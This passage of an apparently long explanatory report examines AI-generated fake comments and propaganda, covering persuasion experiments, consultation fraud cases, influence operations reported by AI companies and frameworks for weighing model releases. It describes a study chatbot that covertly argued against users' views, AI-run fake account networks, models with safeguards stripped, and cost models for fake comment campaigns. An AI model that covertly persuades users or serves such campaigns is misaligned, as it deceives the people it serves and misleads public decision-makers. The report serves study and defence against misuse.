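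Suppose a comment moved each of its readers by 7 points, as the 200-word messages did. If one in 330 people who saw the post read the comment, the average effect across all 330 would be about 0.02 points. The real figure would vary by site and would be much higher on a forum such as Reddit, where people come for the comments.

The few who do read comments may well be affected. In a linked survey experiment, Donati and Song showed 3,868 people three of the posts. Two opposing comments under each post reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2 per cent and made attitudes less favourable to its cause, while supportive comments did little. On Facebook, opposing comments also increased reactions, comments and shares by 43 per cent, from a very low base, and most of the additional activity supported the post.

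*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared a survey-style conversation with everyday chatbot use in the same pool of participants. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

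The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote about a payment of $1,500 a month, that would mean a shift of about 1 percentage point from the covert argument, which could be due to chance, and about 21 points from the open conversation.

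The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, which explains part of the gap. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economics. But even among those who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words compared with 212. Even so, users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

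Velez and colleagues tested what an AI company could do with its own chatbot, so their result doesn't directly apply to fake accounts. A stranger online can comment on a subject the reader hasn't raised, but lacks the trust that people may develop in an assistant they use every day. The general warning about survey results still applies to both, because the same people who were easy to persuade in a survey were hard to persuade outside it.

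### When the number is the message

None of these experiments tests the effect of large numbers, which is the main reason for posting fake comments in bulk. Goldstein's readers saw one article at a time and Donati and Song's saw two comments per post, whereas a campaign might post thousands. Readers who never open the comments can still see the total. In the Facebook experiment, people were about 19 per cent more likely to expand a post when it had comments, whichever side the comments took. A large number of comments may also influence readers who wouldn't be convinced by any single one.

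Unlike people scrolling through Facebook, US agencies have to consider every relevant comment, so a thousand fake ones take up staff time even if none are convincing. Persuasion scores measure very little of this danger. Weiss showed that a small, old model can produce enough comments to cause it.

Coordinated accounts could also talk to one another to imitate a real discussion. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes "AI swarms", persistent groups of AI agents that adapt to a platform's feedback and make an organised campaign look like ordinary conversation. The team's software simulates such campaigns and records who sees what, which can help defenders prepare, but simulated people may not react as real ones do. The Zurich researchers used many accounts on a live forum, but they tested individual arguments, not the effect of an apparent crowd. An ethical experiment on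 crowds would probably need volunteers on a purpose-built forum, much as Velez and colleagues recruited people to use the team's own chatbot.

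## What have real fake-comment and propaganda campaigns done with text generators?

In late 2023, bots sent most of the responses to a UK government consultation on smoking and vaping. This is one of the largest known cases of fake participation since ChatGPT appeared, but there is no sign that whoever ran the bots used a text generator.

### Ticked boxes in the UK vaping consultation

A UK government consultation on smoking and youth vaping ran from 12 October to 6 December 2023 and received 118,756 responses. According to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), bots submitted 90,835 of them. Officials called these responses fraudulent and analysed only the other 27,921.

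Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath analysed the case in the journal Tobacco Control in October 2026, using data they obtained under freedom of information law. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the bot responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9 per cent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. With the bots, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, whereas 79.6 per cent were in favour once the bots were excluded.

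The evidence points only to automation, although the Guardian described the senders as AI bots. The form had 27 boxes for written comments, and the bots left them all empty. A short script that repeatedly ticked the same checkboxes could have produced all the responses. Maani and Gilmore wrote only of bots and automated responses, and did not say what technology produced them.

Officials recognised the bots by their behaviour. Many responses were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a few internet addresses, and the data did not fit the path a person takes through the form. A text generator would not have hidden any of this. It could have filled the empty boxes with thousands of differently worded objections. If those had passed the same checks, they might have mattered, because officials used software to group individuals' written answers into themes.

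Nobody outside the government has been able to verify the count. The health department refused to release all the responses because of the cost, and it withheld technical and demographic data under national security and law enforcement exemptions. The small number of internet addresses makes it unlikely that a social media campaign sent real people to the form to answer a few questions, although nearly all the flagged responses said the sender had heard of the consultation on social media.

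The sender is unknown too. Maani and Gilmore thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign and was consistent with past efforts by the tobacco industry. They cited an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. That consultation is weak evidence about the bots, because real people can take part in a campaign.

The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) presents the case as the first of its kind in public health. The bots don't seem to have changed the policy, since the department ignored them and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. There were far more fake comments on net neutrality in 2017.

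### Borrowed names in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have encouraged people to replace gas heaters with electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced them to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company.

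The headline is more definite than the evidence, because the reporters could not establish how CiviClick had used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the company's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. The agency examined the emails' language and metadata. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency found the emails suspect but did not conclude that AI had generated them.

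The evidence is better that some emails used the names of people who had not agreed to send them. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent an email and three knew nothing about it. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written.

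Five replies are too few to show how common the problem was. Even if they came from a random sample of the senders, three denials out of five would be compatible with a true share of anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who have never heard of a rule may be more likely than others to query a strange email, or to delete it as spam. Clevinger said CiviClick had approached more than half a million people from its own database. If so, about one in 25 of them sent a message, and the company would not have needed to invent senders.

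Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but a consultant has an interest in claiming success. People inside the agency also believed the emails had influenced the board. They could be right, since a change of two votes would have reversed the decision. But nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and many of the 250 or so people who joined the meeting objected to the cost. The emails' effect cannot be separated from the effect of these other pressures.

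Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them had not written. CiviClick was also involved in that campaign. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments against air-quality rules in a campaign run by Speak4, another company that advertises its use of AI. In all three places, people discovered the impersonation by contacting the supposed senders. A detector could not have revealed it, because detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, not whether the person named on it agreed to send it.

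### Real people, machine-written comments

The best evidence of machine-written text in a consultation comes from a case where most of the senders may have been genuine. In 2026 the European Commission received more than 80,000 responses on its plans to tighten tobacco laws. The Dutch broadcasters NOS and Pointer ran about 65,000 of them, from 15 countries, through the AI-text detector Pangram. The share almost certainly written by AI was 35 per cent according to Torbidoni (2026), *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation*, and about 30 per cent according to Dutch News' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*.

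Even the lower figure implies nearly 20,000 machine-written responses. False alarms are unlikely to explain this. At the 0.5 per cent error rate it had on Amazon reviews, Pangram would wrongly flag only about 325 of 65,000 responses. The detector may do worse in other languages, but its error rate would have to be about 60 times higher to account for the whole result.

Pointer traced most of the Dutch responses to a tool made by the tobacco company Philip Morris International. People reached it by scanning a code on posters in tobacco shops. After they answered multiple-choice questions, the tool offered to write a first-person text that they could send to the Commission. It drew on about 50 prepared responses, almost all of which opposed stricter rules. The company called it "an artificial intelligence tool", which leaves unclear whether the model behind it was hosted or open-weight.

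Philip Morris answered that users could edit the text and decide whether to submit it. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the citizens were fake, because a smoker who chooses an answer, reads the resulting comment and sends it probably agrees with it. People who find writing difficult may also need such help to take part at all. The defence is weaker on the question of balance, because a tool that offers arguments almost entirely for one side does more than help people express what they already think.

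The tool also made an organised campaign harder to recognise. Officials can count a letter signed by thousands as one letter, but when the wording varies, the same campaign looks like thousands of people who each thought of the argument themselves. That impression is false even if the senders are real and sincere.

Anti-tobacco campaigners at Generation Without Tobacco condemned the tool in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), accusing manufacturers of presenting their own interests as citizen participation. The Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded Philip Morris in August 2026 because the campaign broke the ban on tobacco advertising, according to Dutch News' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*. The ruling did not depend on whether the comments were genuine.

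An earlier EU consultation, on tobacco taxes, seems to have involved impersonation. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects 'Coordinated' Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* describes thousands of largely anonymous responses that arrived in the final hours, along with apparently fake submissions in the names of public health experts. The Commission did not identify the senders. The Critic objected that 18,480 responses were not many for a tax affecting tens of millions of people, when 4.6 million people had answered a 2018 EU consultation on daylight saving time. That comparison is a good reason not to treat a large number of responses as proof of fraud, but it does not explain the submissions in other people's names.

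California has tried to distinguish people from machines in law. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) records that the governor approved the bill on 30 September 2026. According to a California Assembly analysis, the word "person" would no longer cover AI systems or automated agents when the public deals with government agencies. A committee proposed amendments to protect people who use AI to help them take part. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would make participation harder without doing much about fraud. Their second objection has some merit, because the Southern California agency needed to know whether the people named on the emails had agreed to send them, and a new definition of "person" would not have helped it find out.

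### A million comments without writing any

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the number of comments shown on regulations.gov, the website through which most US federal agencies collect public comments. People who attached a file to a comment could state how many people or organisations the comment represented, and the website added any number up to 999,999 to the total (Marcum and Haddad, 2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*). When Marcum and Haddad tested this on a proposal from the Bureau of Land Management, the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

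| Proposal | Comments received, according to the website | Comments posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Marcum and Haddad's own test |
| Rules for federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated entries |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Unknown, possibly inflated entries |
| Protection of waterways | 121,798 | 2,095 | Agency posted one copy of each mass letter |

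Journalists had cited about 500,000 comments on the grant rules as a sign of public interest. More than 164,000 people or groups had commented, so the cited figure was about three times too high. The agency that runs the website removed the question on 4 September 2026 and later explained that the total includes unpublished comments, but it did not correct the old totals.

The waterways proposal shows that a large gap between the number of comments received and the number published is not always suspicious. Agencies may still be reviewing comments or may publish only one copy of a form letter. Marcum and Haddad found that the two numbers were close for most of a random sample of 300 proposed rules.

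Growth in comment numbers is, on its own, little evidence of AI use, because the numbers were rising long before text generators became widely available. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports an average of 46,000 published comments a year on proposed rules between 2000 and 2007, 279,000 between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million between 2016 and 2025. Most of that last period came before ChatGPT. A few proposals that attract huge organised responses account for much of the total, and such proposals are becoming more common.

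Marcum and Paine also point out that US administrative law does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive. An agency that considers only the substance of comments has little reason to be swayed by 10,000 versions of the same objection. Numbers are likely to matter more to bodies such as the Southern California board, some of whose members hold elected office.

### Propaganda sites that left their instructions in

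Investigators of influence operations often have better evidence of machine authorship, because operators make mistakes or because the company that hosts the model can read their prompts. The Russian-backed site DC Weekly published articles that still contained instructions to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-3. These instructions let Morgan Wack and colleagues compare the site before and after it began using AI. In *Generative propaganda*, they also found that it covered a wider range of subjects after the change.

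The comparison follows one site over time and includes no similar site that did not adopt AI, so extra staff or money could have contributed to the change.

The network connected with DC Weekly later changed models. Recorded Future, a security company that calls the network CopyCop, reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network was running altered versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on its own machines instead of relying on Western AI services. These versions lacked the usual safeguards. The network had also added more than 200 websites that year.

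This is one of the clearest documented cases of propagandists using an open-weight model. The network had already increased its output with a hosted model, so it did not need open weights to get started, but open weights gave it a supply of text that no company could cut off. The number of websites shows only how much the network produced, since an operator can register hundreds of sites that hardly anyone reads.

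### Comment networks with few real readers

OpenAI's threat reports come closest to what people feared in 2019, because several describe people using its hosted models to write comments in bulk. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes an operation of Chinese origin that OpenAI named Sneer Review. The operators used ChatGPT to write short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu for TikTok, X, Reddit, Facebook and other sites. For example, they generated comments criticizing a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, and then an article claiming that the game had provoked widespread anger.

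The operators often generated both a post and the replies to it, so a count of those replies would have measured the operation's own activity rather than its audience's. They also used ChatGPT to write internal performance reviews describing their work, which helped OpenAI understand how the operation was organised.

In the same report, OpenAI linked a second operation to a marketing company in the Philippines. The operation produced many short comments for TikTok and Facebook in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Most supported President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or attacked his vice-president, Sara Duterte. Ben Nimmo, one of OpenAI's lead investigators, told reporters that the operations in the report had generally not gained more engagement by using AI.

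In February 2025, OpenAI reported on an operation it called Sponsored Discontent, which did better with articles than with comments. Its English comments attacking a Chinese dissident drew little response. But news sites in Latin America published its Spanish articles criticising the United States, in some cases as sponsored content. These sites gave the articles an established audience, which good wording alone could not have done.

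In *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025), Anthropic described a commercial service that used its hosted model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake accounts for several clients. The service used Claude to write comments and decide when each account should comment, share or like a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, but Anthropic thought the operators wanted lasting relationships more than sudden attention, so counting viral posts would understate their success. Anthropic did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

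Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reports that propaganda groups used its Gemini models for research, translation and writing. Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of this use. Google concluded that attackers of all kinds were becoming more productive but had not yet developed new capabilities.

A case that OpenAI published in February 2026 shows how little a company may see of an operation. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but hashtags attacking Takaichi appeared online within a month. The user then returned to have ChatGPT edit reports on the work, which is mainly how OpenAI learned about the campaign.

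### The campaigns that nobody counts

Most of these operations seem to have achieved little, but the record may be misleading because some campaigns are harder to find than others. In a hypothetical set of 100 campaigns, 20 influence many people. If investigators uncover 10 per cent of the effective campaigns and 60 per cent of the others, they will find 2 effective campaigns and 48 ineffective ones. Only 4 per cent of the campaigns they find will have worked, compared with 20 per cent of all campaigns. The bias could also run the other way, because a campaign that reaches millions of people is more likely to attract investigators. We can't tell from the records alone which effect is larger.

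They also overrepresent hosted models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can look for abuse among their own users, but Meta cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy of Llama. Outsiders usually learn which model a campaign ran only if its operators make a mistake, such as publishing their instructions to the model. A long list of cases involving ChatGPT therefore does not show that propagandists prefer it to open-weight models.

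Records of fake comments in consultations are even sparser. The UK bots were crude enough to be detected, and Maani worries that later campaigns will be harder to catch. Agencies could learn more by routinely asking a random sample of the people named on comments whether they sent them. An agency would need nearly 100 replies to estimate the share of false names to within about 10 percentage points. At the response rate in Southern California, it would have to contact about 3,300 people, and it still would not know whether those who replied resembled those who did not.

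## How can a lab weigh the help to attackers against the help to defenders?

A published text generator can help propagandists write fake comments and help researchers and websites guard against them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide which side gains more. It leaves aside the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so its framework covers only part of a release decision.

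### What each side gains from a release

Attackers gain nothing from a release if they would have worked out the same knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers anyway. A state agency with its own machine learning researchers could probably have trained a model like GPT-2. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by the most capable attackers, because most attackers have less talent and computing power. How much attackers gain also depends on what the lab publishes, because many groups could rebuild a model from a paper but far fewer could have come up with the ideas in it.

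To use published research, attackers also have to notice it, understand it and supply whatever is missing, which is more work with a paper alone than with a finished tool. Defensive research can help attackers too. When Grover's developers used their detector to filter Grover's own articles, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

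Defenders also gain little from a release if they would have reached the same insight on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that Facebook employs many AI researchers, so the companies best able to act on a paper may have the least need for it. A release can alert defenders to a danger only if it wasn't already obvious, and it was obvious without DeepCom's code that a comment generator could write fake comments.

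A useful insight protects people only if someone turns it into a solution that spreads. Whether that happens depends on how many people work on the problem, whether an effective defence exists, and how many others have to adopt it. A website can add a check to its comment form that applies to everyone who uses it, but teaching the public to doubt what it reads requires millions of people to change their habits.

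Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula for combining these factors, but they recommend comparing several ways of publishing. A lab could, for example, release defensive tools more widely than the generator. They also advise judging a whole line of research instead of a single model. Some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but within months Grover and CTRL let users choose the headline or the style.

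### The attackers in the middle

The attackers who gain most from a release are skilled enough to use it but could not have produced it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability.

Different parts of a release help different people in the middle band. A new idea is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled programmers, since experts could write their own from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Max Weiss, who was in the middle band, fine-tuned a free GPT-2 model to write his Medicaid comments. He spent less than $100, which was probably far too little to train a model from scratch.

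As text generators become easier to use, more people can misuse them. Hagendorff called this "deskilling", citing websites where anyone could generate text with a large language model even while some labs were holding such models back. A skilled group can also make misuse easier for others. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team could strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A lab that counts only the people able to modify its model will therefore underestimate how many can misuse it.

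Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds time to this picture. Suppose a group without access to a model has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute, at a rate of λ per year. If the model is worth q to the group, the expected value that an immediate release still adds after t years is

q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, the release adds 39 per cent of the model's full value for these attackers and 50 per cent for defenders. It adds nearly 100 per cent for casual troublemakers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. Withholding can therefore delay defenders for longer than the most dangerous attackers, while still stopping many casual troublemakers.

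These rates are assumed, and Commey found that the best policy depended strongly on such assumptions. Depending on the assumptions, the best policy was hosted or gated access, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, or open weights with almost no safeguards. The model is more useful for identifying which groups a lab should ask about than for choosing a policy.

### Why a software flaw is easier to fix

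In 2019 both sides of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", which means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied GPT-2, cited the same practice to argue against OpenAI. He told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

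Disclosure works well for software flaws because the maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway, so secrecy offers little protection.

In other fields, published flaws can be harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only way to fix the flaw completely was to replace the locks, building by building, with ones that had no master key. Locksmiths, who were used to more secrecy, called the publication irresponsible.

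Text generators exploit the assumption that comments come from people, which is even harder to replace. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this to criminals imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and they would lose something valuable if they stopped. Warning people about fake text causes a similar loss, because they may come to distrust genuine writing too. Patched software, by contrast, usually works as well as before.

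This argument is stronger for open discussion than for official consultations, because an agency can check with the people named on comments without changing how anyone reads. However, each agency has to adopt the practice separately.

Disclosing software flaws has become a less reliable way to protect users. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the usual 90-day wait before publication protects users only if attackers don't already know the flaw, the maker patches it before attackers find it, and users can install the patch before attackers work backwards from it to build an attack. AI now helps many people find the same flaw, and it has cut the time needed to turn a patch into an attack from days or weeks to hours.

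In a game-theoretic analysis by Landolt and colleagues, giving attackers and defenders the same new model at once does not help defenders, because attackers have fewer steps to complete. They therefore propose giving new models to defenders first, which gives defenders a temporary lead. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release.

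For text generators, the difficulty is how long the fix takes. Commey points out that early access gives defenders a head start only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the early period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

This example uses Commey's rate of 0.95 a year for the attackers and a delay of nine months, the time GPT-2's release took. If a fix takes a month on average, like many software patches, the chance that it is ready in time is about 93 per cent. The chance falls to about 12 per cent if the fix takes four years, as a change in public habits easily might. The two repair times are invented, but they show why a delay long enough to patch software may achieve little against fake comments.

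### If someone else will publish anyway

Researchers often defend a release by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, ten labs could all publish something that none of them thought should be public, because each expected another lab to publish it.

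The rule restrains only those who accept it. Leahy acted in the spirit of the rule when he kept his copy of GPT-2 private, but the Brown students published theirs. A lab that is alone in following the rule gives up the benefits of publishing and may prevent no harm. It may still help to establish a norm, as Leahy hoped to do.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that a release adds only a little to what is already public. This conflicts directly with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which puts that comparison at the centre of its framework. The framework has six steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of closed models and older technology. The right-hand column below applies the steps to fake comments.

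| Step | Fake comments in a public consultation |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A lobbying firm submits thousands of comments under other people's names |
| Existing risk | Templates produced more than a million comments in the 2017 net neutrality case |
| Existing defences | Searches for similar texts, limits on submissions, puzzles that keep out bots |
| Evidence of added risk | How many more fakes get through when a language model varies the wording |
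| Ease of new defences | Agencies can contact a sample of the named senders |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Nobody knows how many campaigns go unnoticed |

The fourth step is usually the weakest. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of different misuses and found the analysis incomplete in six. On their own, the studies did not show that open models had increased the danger, though this did not make them wrong. But the framework doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image generators had added considerable risk of non-consensual sexual images, because users could fine-tune the models to depict particular people. Several of them worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but this conclusion went against their employers' interests.

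Small increases in risk can still add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. If each new model raises the risk by 5 per cent over the last, 20 releases will raise it by about 165 per cent, although no single increase looks alarming. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

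The two positions are easier to reconcile if a lab separates what others have already published from what they might publish. Withholding a model protects hardly anyone if thousands of people have already downloaded an equivalent. But a rival that hasn't yet released one may be waiting to see what everyone else does. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is persuasive when a rival might release an equivalent, but it seems too strict when one is already public.

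### The most optimistic lab decides

Even if every lab wants to do the right thing, a mistaken release becomes more likely as the number of labs grows. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which every member cares about the common good and can take an action that affects everyone. Each may misjudge the action's value, so a harmful action can go ahead because just one member thinks it is beneficial.

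Let V be the true value of a release, negative if it does harm, and suppose that each of N labs estimates V with an independent random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one lab wrongly decides to publish is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose publishing would do net harm, and each lab's error in estimating that harm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to the harm. A single lab would then publish by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. If labs judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50 per cent with four labs and 82 per cent with ten. More than five groups had rebuilt GPT-2 by August 2019.

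The curse also affects comparisons with what is already public, because the most optimistic lab sets the baseline. Once it has released a model, every other lab can truthfully say that releasing a similar one adds little risk.

As remedies, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that labs share their evidence or defer to a majority vote or an existing institution. A lab that can't consult the others can require a larger expected benefit before it acts. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, two labs should each act only if they estimate the value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations. With four labs, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

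Deference also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would probably have objected. They caution that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. They also note that the problem reverses when anyone can block an action. If every member of a release committee has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides, and the lab will withhold too much.

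Others think people invoke the curse too readily. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people treat the curse as a flaw affecting all agents, rational or not. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree, since their model shows that rational agents can adjust for it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action, complaining that people often cite the curse to stop others from acting.

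The curse is probably weaker among AI labs than these numbers suggest, because the labs read the same research and their errors are not independent. It also makes a mistaken release more likely only when releasing the model would do harm, and there is little sign that the Brown students' copy of GPT-2 did any. But it explains why one lab's caution can't protect the public for long when several others have the same model.

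### What a propagandist saves

None of these frameworks puts a price on an attacker's gain. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, does so for short social media posts. Musser compares people who write every post with people who review a model's output and discard what they can't use. The second method is cheaper if

(w / (αL) + g) / p < w / L

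where w is the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α how many times faster the person can review a post than write one, g the cost of generating one, and p the share of the model's posts that are usable. Generation costs so little that the condition is roughly p > 1/α. If people review five times as fast as they write, the model saves money once about one post in five is usable.

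Musser drew on press reports about Russian propaganda operations for wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and writing speeds of 5 to 25 posts an hour. On these figures, a post written by a person costs about 44 cents on average. Reviewing speeds were harder to estimate, so Musser assumed that reviewing a post was between 2 and 10 times as fast as writing one. On average, a model began to save money when 25 per cent of its posts were usable, with a range of 12 to 51 per cent. If 75 per cent were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

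Musser also compared spending $600 to fine-tune a free model, so that 85 per cent of its posts were usable, with spending $4.6 million to train a perfect one. Training the perfect model would save money only if it wrote more than about 410 million posts. By one estimate, the Chinese government fabricates 448 million social media comments a year, but many separate officials write them, so no single office would recover the cost.

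This complicates the claim that withholding a model can't affect governments because they can build their own. Shevlane and Dafoe's middle band depends on what attackers can do, while Musser considers what is worth their money. A state that could train a model may still prefer a free one, so it can gain from a release. But if an adequate free model already exists, withholding another adds almost nothing to the state's costs.

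Kapoor and colleagues noted that Musser's study did not cover existing defences or evidence of added risk. The criticism is fair, since cheaper posts don't necessarily deceive more people. Musser acknowledged that accounts and distribution may cost more than writing the posts, and that the study's wage data came almost entirely from Russia.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. A writer earns $10 an hour and writes 10 comments, so each one costs $1.00. The same person can review 50 machine-written comments an hour, at 20 cents each, and generating each one costs another cent. The cost of a usable comment is therefore

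$0.21 / p

If half the comments are usable, each usable one costs $0.42. With a weaker model that produces 30 per cent usable comments, the cost is $0.70.

Now suppose a lab has published the weaker model and withheld the better one. An attacker can rebuild the better model for $50,000, the Brown students' estimate for their copy of GPT-2. Rebuilding saves $0.28 per comment, so it pays only above about 180,000 comments. The result changes with the quality of the best free model:

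| Best free model | Cost per usable comment | Saving from the withheld model | Rebuilding pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so people write everything | $1.00 | $0.58 | about 86,000 comments |
| 30% usable | $0.70 | $0.28 | about 180,000 comments |
| 45% usable | $0.47 | $0.05 | about 1.1 million comments |
| 50% usable, the same as the withheld model | $0.42 | nothing | never |

When a free model of equal quality exists, withholding the better-known one no longer hinders attackers, because they can use the free model instead of rebuilding the withheld one. Withholding it only deprives people who would have preferred the lab's version.

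Publishing the weaker model cuts the cost of each fake comment from $1.00 to $0.70, but it also gives attackers less reason to rebuild the better model. A campaign of about 91,000 comments, the number that bots sent to the UK vaping consultation, would be large enough to justify rebuilding it if no free model were available, but not if the weaker one were.

Withholding a model costs an attacker at most the price of rebuilding it, which is $50,000. Using the weaker model instead adds $2,800 to the cost of a 10,000-comment campaign. The limit falls as training gets cheaper. In January 2026, a GPT-2-class model cost $73 to train, and at that price rebuilding would be cheaper than using the weaker model for campaigns of more than about 260 comments.

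The 50 per cent figure is realistic for short texts. Weiss used the smallest GPT-2 and kept 48 per cent of the comments he read, so even a perfect model could have cut his reviewing by only about half.

### What the sum leaves out

The attacker's savings don't measure the harm to the public. If the attacker needs a fixed number of comments, a better model only lowers the cost. But an attacker with a fixed budget of $42,000 could buy 100,000 comments with the better model, compared with 60,000 with the weaker one. Better wording could also make each comment more convincing, but the calculation doesn't include this effect because it counts all usable comments equally.

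The calculation also leaves out defenders' gains. Suppose releasing the better model helps websites remove 40 per cent of its comments and none of the weaker model's. Each surviving comment then costs $0.42 / 0.6, or $0.70, so the attacker no longer saves anything by using the better model. That removal rate would be optimistic for short comments, since fine-tuning has defeated even good detectors.

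Kapoor and colleagues say that openness makes research easier, allows outside scrutiny, increases competition, enables new applications, and lets more people decide what a model may say. They acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh these benefits against the added risk, and that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

A lab could at least work out how harmful the comments would have to be to change its decision. Suppose a release brings other users $1 million in benefits and leads to 400,000 extra fake comments. The release does more good than harm unless the average comment does more than $2.50 worth of damage. Nobody has measured the actual damage per comment, which would range from almost nothing for a comment that no one opens to several dollars in staff time alone for one that an official spends ten minutes reading.

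## Does offering a model only through a hosted service prevent misuse?

A lab can sell access to a model instead of publishing it or keeping it secret. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in June 2020, seven months after it published the full GPT-2. It kept the weights on its own servers and opened an API to approved customers.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing its models' weights. First, customers' payments would fund its research. Second, the models were so large and costly to run that only big companies could have made much use of a download, while a service would also reach small ones. Third, OpenAI could start with a few customers, admit more over time and respond to misuse by cutting off anyone who did harm. It added that disinformation had been one of its main worries about GPT-2, and that such misuse is hard to prevent once a model is public.

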